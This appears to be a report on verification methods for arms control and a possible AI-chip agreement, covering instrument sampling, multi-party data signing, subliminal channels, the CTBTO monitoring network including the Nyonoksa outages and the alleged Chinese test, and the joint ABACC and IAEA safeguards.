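The host is most likely to succeed if it doctors two copies, which gives it a 13.3% chance. But exposure is then four times as likely as success, compared with three times as likely with one doctored copy, so a host that fears exposure would doctor only one, or none.

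More teardowns help only up to a point. If the host doctors a single copy and the inspector happens to choose it for use, the teardowns will find nothing, so the host always has at least a 1/*N* chance of cheating successfully. With ten copies, five teardowns reduce the host's best chance to this minimum of 10%, and further teardowns would not lower it. Adding copies without adding teardowns also has a limit. With three teardowns, the host's best chance never falls below 10.5%, even with thousands of copies. To reduce it to 1% with a hundred copies, the inspector would have to tear down fifty.

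Repeating the process with a new batch of ten copies on each visit works better. If the host had to deceive the inspector on three visits, its chance of succeeding every time would be about 0.2%. If the parties kept using the same instrument, the host would need to succeed only once.

The spares may be doctored even if the inspector finds nothing in the laboratory. If the host doctors two of the ten copies, there is a one-in-three chance that both end up among the six in storage, where the inspector would miss them. In that case, if the instrument breaks and the parties replace it with a random spare, the replacement has a one-in-three chance of being doctored. The parties should therefore do a new teardown before putting any spare into service.

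The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognises a doctored copy. If the inspector does so only half the time, the host does best by doctoring five copies, and its chance of success rises to 22.6%. A hidden function inside a complex processor might well be that hard to find, which is one reason sampling AI chips would be harder than sampling radiation detectors.

### Custody inside the host's building

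Authentication remains difficult under random selection, which gives the inspector more time and better access in exchange for a harder custody problem, as MacArthur and colleagues put it in their paper on the technique. The inspector has to be sure that nobody swaps or alters the copy chosen for use before the measurement, or swaps the teardown copies before they reach its laboratory. Part of this custody takes place in a building that the host controls, perhaps far from the border. The host must also keep custody of the certified copies, but that is much easier on its own territory.

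A host might also deceive inspectors through misdirection, as stage magicians do. *Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, examines this risk, drawing on psychology and a workshop at Los Alamos. People often fail to notice a change when they are looking at something else, and most believe that they would notice. A fire alarm, a medical emergency or even a birthday cake could distract inspectors while someone exchanges one box for another. Hauck and colleagues recommend putting the selected copies into tamper-indicating enclosures immediately and treating anything unusual as a possible distraction.

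A host could also influence which copies the inspector picks. Inspectors in a hurry may take the copies with the longest power cords because these are easier to set up. If such a trick led the inspector to use one particular copy half the time, a host who doctored only that copy would succeed half the time, however many others went to the laboratory. Hauck and colleagues advise inspectors to choose as a group, picking the copies for use and for teardown together and deciding only afterwards which is which. Using dice or a random number generator would be safer.

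Custody usually relies on seals and cameras. Kouzes and colleagues point out that using both forces the host to defeat two different devices at once. But Johnston and Warner, specialists at Argonne National Laboratory in defeating security devices, report in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that they often find measures, including in nuclear safeguards, that look protective but would hardly hinder a real adversary. If the seals are of that kind, the host's real chance could be much higher than 13.3%.

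Smaller parts are easier for the inspector to take home. MacArthur and colleagues describe a neutron detector made of six identical slabs, which the inspector could select one at a time. Extra slabs also cost less than extra detectors. But the parts cannot be too small, because small parts are easier to lose track of. Dividing the detector into slabs also does not by itself reduce the chance that a doctored part is used. If six of sixty slabs are used, a single doctored slab has a 10% chance of ending up in the detector, the same as the chance of selecting one doctored detector out of ten.

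### Goodwill and reciprocity

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron assume that both parties are committed to the agreement. Selection and teardown do not need this assumption, since the odds above describe a host that cheats as cleverly as it can. Joint development does, because engineers have to explain their designs to a rival's engineers and take each other's worries seriously. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, even the United States and Britain disagreed during an exercise about whether the inspector had to justify its authentication work.

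They also expect reciprocity to restrain both sides. The host demands total confidence that its secrets are safe, while the inspector has to settle for "appropriate" confidence in the readings. A host that exploits this imbalance can expect the same treatment when it is the inspector on the next visit. This works only if the host expects a next visit and cares about its result. A government that could finish a forbidden training run before the next visit would have little reason to hold back.

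Brotz notes that in a treaty with many parties, some may inspect without ever being hosts. In an AI agreement, a neutral state with no large data centres would be one of these. The host could not retaliate in kind if the neutral state made unreasonable demands, and the neutral state could not do so if the host obstructed it. Both would therefore need written rules, whereas two rivals that inspect each other might rely on mutual restraint.

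The veto protects both sides from a bad design, but it also lets a government that regrets signing easily escape the agreement by rejecting one design after another, without ever tampering with a device. Negotiators could limit this by naming an existing instrument that the parties must use if they have not agreed on a new one by a fixed date.

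## Signing sensor data so that no party can forge it alone

Even an instrument that passes every teardown has to send its readings home over a cable that starts on the host's territory. Gustavus Simmons, head of the mathematics department at Sandia National Laboratories, worked through the 1970s and 1980s on how the recipient could trust those readings. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (Simmons, 1988) lists an early record of this work, a patent application for a "digital data authenticator" dated 30 June 1972.

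His main case was a limit on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union would each place seismometers on the other's soil to record underground explosions. A treaty they signed in 1974 allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, suggested that such stations might let the two countries lower the limit to ten kilotons or even one. Sandia was also building the hardware, and in the late 1970s it fielded an unattended seismic station in less than 18 months, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*.

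The inspector worries that the host will replace the record of an explosion with a quiet one or replay an earlier day's record. In *The Practice of Authentication*, Simmons therefore defines authentication to cover replayed data as well as forgeries and alterations. The host worries that the sensor package contains more than a seismometer. Diffie gives the example of an instrument that also detects a weapon's staging (how one part of a thermonuclear bomb sets off the next), which no test limit covers. If the two sides have a dispute, other governments need some reason to believe one of them.

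### One secret key at both ends

In the simplest design, the sensor and the inspector share a secret key. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985), the sensor adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. If the host changes any part of the encrypted message, the whole message decrypts to nonsense, almost certainly without the zeros. A host that sent 64 random bits would produce the zeros once in 65,536 attempts on average.

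But the host then sees only encrypted data leaving its territory. Simmons describes a partial remedy, in which the host receives the key for each message as soon as the exchange is over. The host can then decrypt the message and confirm that it contained only the expected reading. Until the key arrives, the host has to trust the inspector, and a long message could already have carried a lot of information out of the country. The host cannot have the key earlier because the same key also encrypts messages, so the host could use it to forge readings.

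In another version, the sensor sends the reading unencrypted, followed by a short code that it computes with the shared key. The host can read everything except the code, which looks like random bits to anyone without the key. The host therefore cannot tell whether those bits are a code or stolen information.

Neither version would persuade an outsider. If the United States showed the United Nations a record of a forbidden Soviet explosion, Moscow could answer that the Americans have the key and wrote the record themselves. Nothing in the record could show whether that was true.

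### A signature that everyone can check

A digital signature removes that objection because it uses one key to sign and a different key to check. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes Simmons's idea as a seismometer with a tamper-proof module that signs each block of data. The seismometer sends the data to both countries and perhaps to a United Nations site. Everyone can read the data and check the signature, but the Soviet Union cannot forge the record because the signing key is inside the module. The host can check each message before passing it on, and Diffie adds that the host could compare the readings with those of its own observatory nearby. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication wherever many states monitor together, as in the worldwide test-ban network.

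In 1979, Sandia announced a circuit board for the seismic stations. It used RSA, a signature scheme that is secure only while nobody can split a certain large number into its prime factors. Diffie's paper shows a Sandia board for 256-bit numbers, which have about 77 decimal digits. He reports that mathematicians could factor 78-digit numbers in hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer by the end of RSA's first decade. A station from 1979 might therefore have needed a new signing unit before it was ten years old.

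A longer number would fix that, but it would still matter who built the module. If American engineers made it, they could have kept a copy of the signing key, and Moscow can again say that the Americans wrote the record. Having the module generate its own key after installation does not help much, because its makers could have rigged the generator to produce a key they can predict. If Soviet engineers made the module, the Americans can likewise suspect that a quiet record was forged.

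### An authenticator from each party

Simmons published his answer in 1988, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each party contributes its own authentication channel, and the package joins the channels. With signatures, each party builds a signing unit, keeps its private key secret, and publishes the matching public key so that others can check its signatures. A record counts only if every party's signature on it is valid. Each party then has to trust only the part it contributed.

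Suppose the host, the inspector and one third state each supply a unit. Every possible coalition then faces the following obstacle.

| Who cooperates | Why they might forge a record | Signatures they cannot make |
|---|---|---|
| Host | To hide its own explosion | Inspector's and third state's |
| Inspector | To accuse the host of an explosion that never happened | Host's and third state's |
| Third state | To start a quarrel between the other two | Host's and inspector's |
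| Host and third state | To hide an explosion from the inspector | Inspector's |
| Inspector and third state | To accuse the host | Host's |
| Host and inspector | To hide from the third state an explosion that both accept | Third state's |
| All three | To deceive everyone else | None |

If the host gains control of the third state, it still cannot forge data without the inspector's signature. The host is protected in the same way if the inspector gains control of the third state. In terms of Hirt and Maurer's adversary structures, the scheme withstands every coalition except one that includes all the parties.

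An outsider has no unit in the package, so it has to judge each record by the parties' interests. A record of an explosion carries the host's signature, and the host is unlikely to forge evidence against itself. A record showing no explosion carries the inspector's signature, and the inspector is unlikely to help the host hide a violation. The outsider can believe both kinds of record unless it suspects that all three parties colluded.

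All this works only if each unit inside the package has its own line to the seismometer. If the reading reached the other two units through the host's, the host could alter it there, and the others would unknowingly sign a false number. Simmons's 1988 paper sets such questions aside by assuming that a sound data-gathering system already exists and that all cheating happens in the data. Its claim that "a complete technical solution is in hand" depends on that assumption.

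### Stopping a record

A party that cannot forge a record alone can still block one. If the inspector's unit stops signing, no record is valid, even if the other two units sign it. The host can get the same result by cutting the cable. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes Sandia sensors that put a counter in every message, which would let the other parties notice the gap but not learn who caused it. An inspector's unit may stop signing because the host overheated it, because the inspector switched it off by a prearranged signal, or because a capacitor failed.

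Simmons also claims that no party, acting alone, can lessen the others' confidence that the data are authentic. When records are blocked, this is true in a narrow sense. The others can trust the earlier records as much as before, but they receive no new ones, and they will become less confident that the host is obeying the treaty.

A harder case is a host that dislikes a record and posts its private key on the internet. The inspector would still trust the record because its own unit signed it. An outsider would have more reason to doubt it, since the inspector and the third state could now forge a record together. With only two units, the inspector could forge one alone, and the two governments would again be contradicting each other. The claim therefore holds for parties with a unit in the package, but not fully for the arbiters whom Simmons also hoped to persuade. To reduce this problem,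 the parties could deposit each record with outsiders when it arrives, so that a key published in June would not cast doubt on a record from May. They could also agree that anyone who publishes a key loses the right to dispute records signed with it.

The parties can make blocking harder by requiring fewer signatures but, as with the alarm rules, this makes forging easier.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to forge | Parties needed to block |
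|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each unit works 99% of the time and the units fail independently, a rule that requires all three signatures would lose about eleven days of data a year, while a two-of-three rule would lose under three hours. But under the two-of-three rule, a host that captured the third state could hide an explosion, so the inspector could no longer rely on its own unit alone. None of these rules helps against a host that cuts the power to the whole package, because that stops every unit at once.

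*Threshold signatures* are a modern way to apply such rules. The parties generate a private key together so that each holds a share and nobody ever holds the whole key. An agreed number of them, such as any three of five, can then produce a single signature that anyone can check with one public key. The balance between forging and blocking is the same as with separate signatures. Checking is simpler, but an ordinary threshold signature does not show who took part, so a refusal is harder to trace.

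Separate signatures also let each party use a different mathematical scheme. In a 1984 conference talk, Simmons described a new and efficient signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, and he reports in a postscript that J. M. Pollard broke it within a week. If one of three units had used that scheme, a forger would still have needed the other two keys. A threshold signature uses one scheme for all the shares, so a similar break would let a forger sign for the whole group.

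### Messages hidden in signatures

Each added unit also gives the host a new reason to fear that signatures could leak its secrets. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces this concern to a 1978 plan in which the United States was the host. The Soviet Union was to verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed message signatures that they could check and the Americans could not forge, but Simmons found that the signatures could carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so hiding two bits in each message would reveal a silo's position in five messages. If the Soviets knew which silos were empty, they could aim only at the full ones.

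The mathematics does not depend on this history, which rests largely on Simmons's own recollection. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) says that he wrote one account about twenty years later, using notes he no longer understood, and quotes a reader who doubts the background story. It also reports that the National Security Agency thought the trick was sound in theory but easy to prevent in practice.

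A *subliminal channel* is a covert channel inside an authentication code or signature. In the simplest example in Simmons's 1985 paper, the inspector has secretly built the system with two signing keys that match one public key. The sensor signs with one key to send a 0 and with the other to send a 1. The host checks the signature, recovers the reading it expected, and finds nothing wrong. To find the hidden bit, the inspector signs the same reading with both keys and sees which result matches the sensor's signature.

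Many signature schemes leave room for far more, because the signer picks a fresh random number each time. The scheme of Taher ElGamal shows how this works. Its public values are a prime *p*, a base *w* and a number *k* = *w*^*u* mod *p*, where *u* is the secret signing key and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a reading *m*, the unit picks a random *r*, computes *x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*, and finds the *y* that solves

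*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Anyone can check that *k*^*x* × *x*^*y* and *w*^*m* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

With toy numbers, let *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, which makes *k* = 17. The reading is 15. The unit should pick *r* at random, but it uses 5, the number it has been instructed to smuggle out. This gives *x* = 20 and *y* = 19. The host computes 17^20 × 20^19 and 5^15, finds that both leave a remainder of 19 when divided by 23, and approves the message. The inspector knows that *u* is 7, so *r* is the only unknown in the equation, and solving it gives 5. The host cannot detect this, because a 5 chosen on purpose looks the same as a 5 that came up by chance. In a full-sized version, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

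Anyone who reads this channel must know the signing key, and could therefore forge signatures too. In the package with three units, the inspector is in this position because it built its own unit and knows the key. This lets the inspector trust its unit, but also lets it read whatever the unit hides. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) reports channels in a later standard that avoid such drawbacks, although none avoids them all. Brotz's sensors use the elliptic-curve version of that standard, which also needs a fresh random number for every signature.

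The host can close the channel by insisting on a scheme in which each reading has only one valid signature. Plain RSA has this property if the inspector generated the public key properly, so the host would also want evidence that the key is sound. Alternatively, the host and inspector can choose the random number jointly. With either method, the host still has to look for signals hidden in the timing of messages or in the last digits of a reading, where a few altered bits would look like noise. Sending messages on an agreed schedule and rounding readings more coarsely before the units sign them would remove most of the opportunity to hide such signals.

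### Before the data reach the signing units

A package with three signing units can still produce a misleading record with valid signatures, like the camera pointed at a photograph of a closed door. Engineers can at least move the signing units closer to the measurement. *Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (DeLand, 2015) lists "downhole encryption" among the laboratory's contributions, meaning that the equipment protects the data in the borehole instead of at the surface, which leaves the host less cable to interfere with. Brotz's sensors sit in enclosures that destroy the private key when they detect tampering. This stops the host from stealing the key but gives it another way to stop the record, by shaking the enclosure and blaming an earthquake.

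The host also controls the ground around the borehole. It can set off its explosion in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shaking, or run heavy machinery nearby to mask it. In both cases the sensor will measure the ground correctly, and all three units will sign a misleading record. Similarly, if three parties sign the readings of a data centre's power meter, the host could supply some of the chips through a second line that bypasses the meter. The signed readings would be accurate but would leave out that power. Someone would have to inspect the hall's wiring to rule this out.

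## Stations run by the monitored state: the nuclear test-ban network

Governments built a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests, but they did not adopt Simmons's package with a signing unit from each party. Each station signs its data with its own key, and the state where it stands owns and runs it. A government planning a secret test would therefore have its own staff inside the stations closest to the explosion. Its main difficulty would be avoiding detection by stations in other countries.

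The network is part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. When complete, it will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, according to *The International Monitoring System* by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Of these, 170 seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Another 80 stations sample the air for *radionuclides*, the radioactive particles and gases that an explosion may release, and 16 laboratories help to identify them. In February, the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities. It also noted that the treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The nine include the United States, China and Russia. Because the treaty is not in force,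 the network operates provisionally.

### Who does what

| Role | Who holds it | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and certification | The CTBTO | Approve a weak station |
| Construction | A contractor, usually chosen by international tender | Plant a flaw in the equipment |
| Operation | A local institution under contract to the CTBTO | Stop the data or disturb the sensor |
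| Processing | The CTBTO's International Data Centre | Leave an event out of its bulletins |
| Interpretation | Each member state | Deny a real test or allege a false one |

The treaty (CTBTO, 2023) puts the network under the authority of the Vienna secretariat, but the host states own and operate the stations. The CTBTO pays for data authentication at every station, even the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, where it generally does not cover running costs.

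The secretariat is the obvious target for anyone who wants to corrupt the whole network, but it has little room to hide anything. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the centre issues automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after an event, and a bulletin reviewed by analysts within two days. Every member state can also get all the raw data, so its own seismologists could find a suspicious event that analysts in Vienna left out. This protection is weaker for states without their own specialists, which receive a software package from the CTBTO to help them read the data. A flaw in that package would affect all of them at once.

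### From the sensor to Vienna

Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a set of slides, describes how the network protects readings on their way to Vienna. The station's equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building, with a switch that detects when someone opens it. Seismic and sound stations report the state of this switch in their regular data stream, and radionuclide stations send a message when it changes. Staff in Vienna monitor these reports.

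A security token inside the station generates the private signing key. The matching public key goes through a secure portal to a certificate authority, which certifies that it belongs to that station. The station signs each block of data, and both Vienna and the national data centres check the signature. A list of withdrawn certificates records when each key was valid. Commands from Vienna, such as an order to calibrate a detector, also carry signatures, which the station must verify. Otherwise, an impostor could order a calibration just before an event of interest.

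When detecting events, the data centre in Vienna does not use data whose digital signature fails verification. This keeps out forgeries, but a host state could remove its own station from the analysis by letting a certificate lapse, which would look more innocent than cutting a cable. Because the data centre and the member states rely on the same certificates, anyone who got a false key certified could deceive all of them.

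### Comparing a station with the others

Signatures don't help if the host interferes with the sensor itself, so Sandia pairs them with checks by analysts, who watch each station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

Suppose a host sets off a one-kiloton device and feeds yesterday's recording into its nearest seismic station. The waves travel at roughly eight kilometres a second, so a station 1,600 kilometres away in another country picks them up after about 200 seconds. With data from a few such stations, the data centre in Vienna can work out when and where the explosion happened, and when the host's own station should have felt it. A quiet record at that moment would be evidence against the host. Yesterday's recording would also lack today's distant earthquakes, which sensitive stations around the world pick up. The host would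 have to add them to the false record almost as they happened, because the network delivers live data within seconds.

A host that wanted to hide a large explosion would need accomplices in every country whose stations could detect it. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no station. Framing an innocent host is also hard, because a rival would have to plant signals with consistent arrival times at stations in several countries.

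The comparison is much weaker for radionuclide stations. Spread evenly over the Earth, the 80 planned stations would each cover 6.4 million square kilometres, about two-thirds of the area of the United States. The wind determines which stations a radioactive cloud reaches, and the cloud can take days or weeks to arrive. Readings at the next station therefore cannot confirm or refute a report of clean air. A host could pump filtered air into its sampler, and the station would sign an accurate measurement of that air instead of the air outside.

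Auxiliary seismic stations have a different weakness because they send data only on request. Analysts in Vienna therefore have less background data to compare with, and the host learns from the request which hour matters. Small explosions are a problem for every type of station, because they may register at only one station.

### August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian weapons test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Analysts outside Russia soon concluded that the weapon involved was a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The accident was not a nuclear test, but it released radioactive material. Of Russia's seven radionuclide stations in the network, only two were still sending data by 13 August, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019).

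The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of the radioactive cloud's possible path. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* gives the arrival times that the simulation implies.

| Station | Went silent | Simulated arrival of the cloud (UTC) | Sending again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 | No |
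| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Off the map, perhaps 15–18 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | None listed | Yes |
| Ussuriysk and Kamchatka | Stayed on | Not near the cloud | Yes |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. Networks fail for innocent reasons too, and the CTBTO lists power cuts and rodents that eat cables among them. But its target allows even its less reliable communication links only about 44 hours of failure a year, and by 20 August Dubna and Kirov had sent no data for ten days.

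Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress showing that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. This rules out five separate breakdowns, but Russia was claiming something closer to a single fault in a shared network. Which stations failed is not conclusive either. If a shared fault had silenced five of the seven stations at random, there would have been a 29% chance that all three in the cloud's simulated path were among them. The dates are more suspicious, because a random fault would have had to silence Dubna and Kirov within about a day of the cloud's expected arrival, and Zalesovo on the day itself.

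Russia's explanation also changed. On 20 August, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the transmissions "strictly voluntary" and said that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. The stations belonged to the Defence Ministry, which had also conducted the missile test (Meduza, *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*, 2019). If the ministry did switch them off, it was probably to protect the missile's design. The mix of isotopes in a cloud can show whether it came from a reactor or from an atomic battery, which produces energy by natural decay, and Russian officials had mentioned only an "isotopic power source".

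Other stations in the network, one seismic and three infrasound, recorded the explosion, but such records cannot show what kind of device exploded. The simulated cloud stayed almost entirely over Russia until it approached Mongolia around 18 August. Monitors in Norway found a little radioactive iodine but did not link it to the accident, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). Russia's own weather service provided the most useful evidence when it listed four isotopes it had detected in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Pollack says that these confirm nuclear fission, and so point to a reactor, but reveal little more.

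In 2017, wind carried a cloud of radioactive ruthenium over much of Europe, where stations detected it and models traced it back to the southern Urals. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* recounts that Russian authorities repeatedly denied that their nuclear plant there was responsible. The denials did little good because the wind had carried the cloud to countries that took their own measurements.

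Switching off the stations also drew suspicion. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, who called "making guilty parties act guilty" an under-appreciated part of verification. The CTBTO was more diplomatic. When Peleduy and Bilibino came back online and began sending their missing data, Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators, on whom his organisation still depended.

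### What hosts owe the network

If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to provide the data. The treaty forbids interference with the verification system, but the same article gives each state the right to prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Russia could have argued that this covered information about a missile engine. An AI agreement would need to deal with this conflict in advance, especially for network taps.

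IPS's *CTBTO's Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* reported in 2016 that some other host states, including Egypt and Iran, had not finished their stations or did not let the data go to Vienna. In 2020, the American government accused China of "blocking the flow of data" from stations on its territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The CTBTO disputed this, as the association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* later noted.

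### The alleged Chinese test

In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that U.S. officials also accused China of *decoupling*, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

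The evidence that US officials made public came from the shared network. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the balance of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural cause was still possible. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

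On 6 February, the CTBTO said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, it added that they had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that it could not assess the cause from these data alone. The statements are compatible, but Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention the events the first time.

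The main difficulty is the event's small size. The CTBTO says the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, gives the State Department's estimate for this event as 10 tonnes. If decoupling in rock weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be 200 to 400 tonnes. This calculation assumes an explosion in a cavity, which is the point in dispute.

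SWP sees support for this in the double signal, since a cavity that collapsed after the explosion could produce a second tremor. The CTBTO's published positions do not fit that explanation well. They are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. But positions estimated from such weak signals may be badly wrong, so they do not disprove the accusation against China either. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but urges Germany to take the accusation seriously.

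The shared data showed that the station recorded something at 9:18 UTC. The United States, the CTBTO and NORSAR all accept this, and none of them has to take Chinese or American instruments on trust. NORSAR could publish its own analysis two days after Yeaw spoke. Nobody outside the American government could have done that if the evidence had been a classified intercept. The data did not show whether the source was an earthquake or an explosion. If it was an explosion, only radionuclides could have proved that it was nuclear, and Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any.

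Better analysis may find more events in the same records. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) re-examines that day's data by comparing waveforms, which can reveal events too faint for routine processing. Kitov describes the network's ordinary detection threshold as uneven across the globe and too high to catch a weapon-sized explosion in a cavity. In September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its own detection of low-yield tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026).

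The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve doubts like these, but only once it is in force. The CTBTO still rehearses them, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Inspectors would arrive within six days of a request. Washington made its accusation public more than five years after the event, when the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed. An inspection would also need 30 votes on a 51-member council, so a host could block it if 22 members declined to vote in favour.

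## Two inspectorates for the same material: Brazil, Argentina and the IAEA

Two inspectorates check the nuclear plants of Brazil and Argentina, whereas the test-ban network has only one, in Vienna. The two countries' jointly owned agency checks their uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the same material. Both apply *safeguards*, the inspectors' term for measures that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

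### The agreements of 1991

In November 1990, Brazil and Argentina declared that they would create a common accounting system for nuclear material and begin inspecting each other's plants, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. On 18 July 1991 they signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The agreement established the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, a set of rules on how plants must measure, record and report the material they hold. It also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to apply those rules.

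Under the original plan, the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear commissions would have inspected each other's plants. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history in a peer-reviewed journal, recounts that negotiators came to fear that any anomaly would set one government against the other, so they put a joint agency in between. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared it to cotton packed between two crystals. The agency would also stand between both countries and the IAEA, because Brazilians distrusted international institutions and worried about industrial espionage.

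The IAEA became involved through a *quadripartite agreement* with the two countries and ABACC, which took effect in March 1994. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). Under Article 2(c), the IAEA must verify the findings of the common system, partly through its own measurements, while taking account of how well that system works. Article 3(b) obliges ABACC and the IAEA to avoid "unnecessary duplication of safeguards activities". Article 1 of an attached protocol lists "the need for ABACC and the Agency each to reach its own independent conclusions", but also calls for joint work wherever feasible.

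These duties conflict. The IAEA can check ABACC's results only by repeating some of its work, but the more it repeats, the less effort ABACC's work saves it.

### One inspection

Suppose the two bodies inspect a Brazilian plant that makes reactor fuel. The operator records every batch of uranium that arrives, leaves or changes form. Brazil reports these changes to ABACC, which keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA an update every month.

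ABACC's inspectors for this visit are Argentines. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) explains that they aren't permanent staff, but normally work at nuclear facilities at home and take on inspections when their country's nuclear commission recommends them. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that these inspectors know the plants they visit in more technical detail than IAEA inspectors may. Brazil can object to individual IAEA inspectors, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors considers the matter.

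The Argentine inspectors first go to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro to collect the plant's accounts, a sampling plan, seals and instruments, according to *30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues. By then, ABACC and the IAEA have coordinated their schedules. At the plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports, count and weigh containers, and measure radiation without opening them. They also check the seals and review the camera recordings.

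ABACC and the IAEA share much of their equipment. They have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for joint use and plan their purchases together. The IAEA has also adopted a system that ABACC developed for auditing records, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*. When both need samples of nuclear material, they take them together from the same randomly selected items. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so it uses laboratories in Brazil and Argentina, and may send a Brazilian sample to an Argentine one.

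Each body then reaches its own conclusion. The Argentine inspectors write a report, and ABACC's headquarters evaluates it, informs Brazil's national authority and gives the IAEA a copy. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, ABACC may classify it as an anomaly and refer it to its governing commission, two of whose four members are Brazilian officials. At the IAEA, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which can take a case to the United Nations Security Council.

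### The argument for two inspectorates

The case for this arrangement rests on three premises:

1. Argentina and Brazil are rivals, so each has a reason to look hard at the other's plants.
2. They might still collude, so a body that belongs to neither should check both.
3. The IAEA reaches its conclusions independently of ABACC, so a fraud has to get past each of them.

If all three are true, Brazil could hide a diversion only by deceiving or winning over both the Argentines and the IAEA.

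But the rivalry was already fading by 1991. In 1974, Brazil's president had ruled out nuclear cooperation until the two countries resolved disputes such as one over a hydroelectric dam, which they settled in 1979. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain, and by 1988 the two presidents had visited enrichment plants that each country had built in secret. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that trust grew first between engineers and later between political leaders. Inspections therefore began after the two countries had reconciled. The United States and China have not reconciled over AI in a comparable way, so ABACC's smooth record is weak evidence of how their inspectors would get on.

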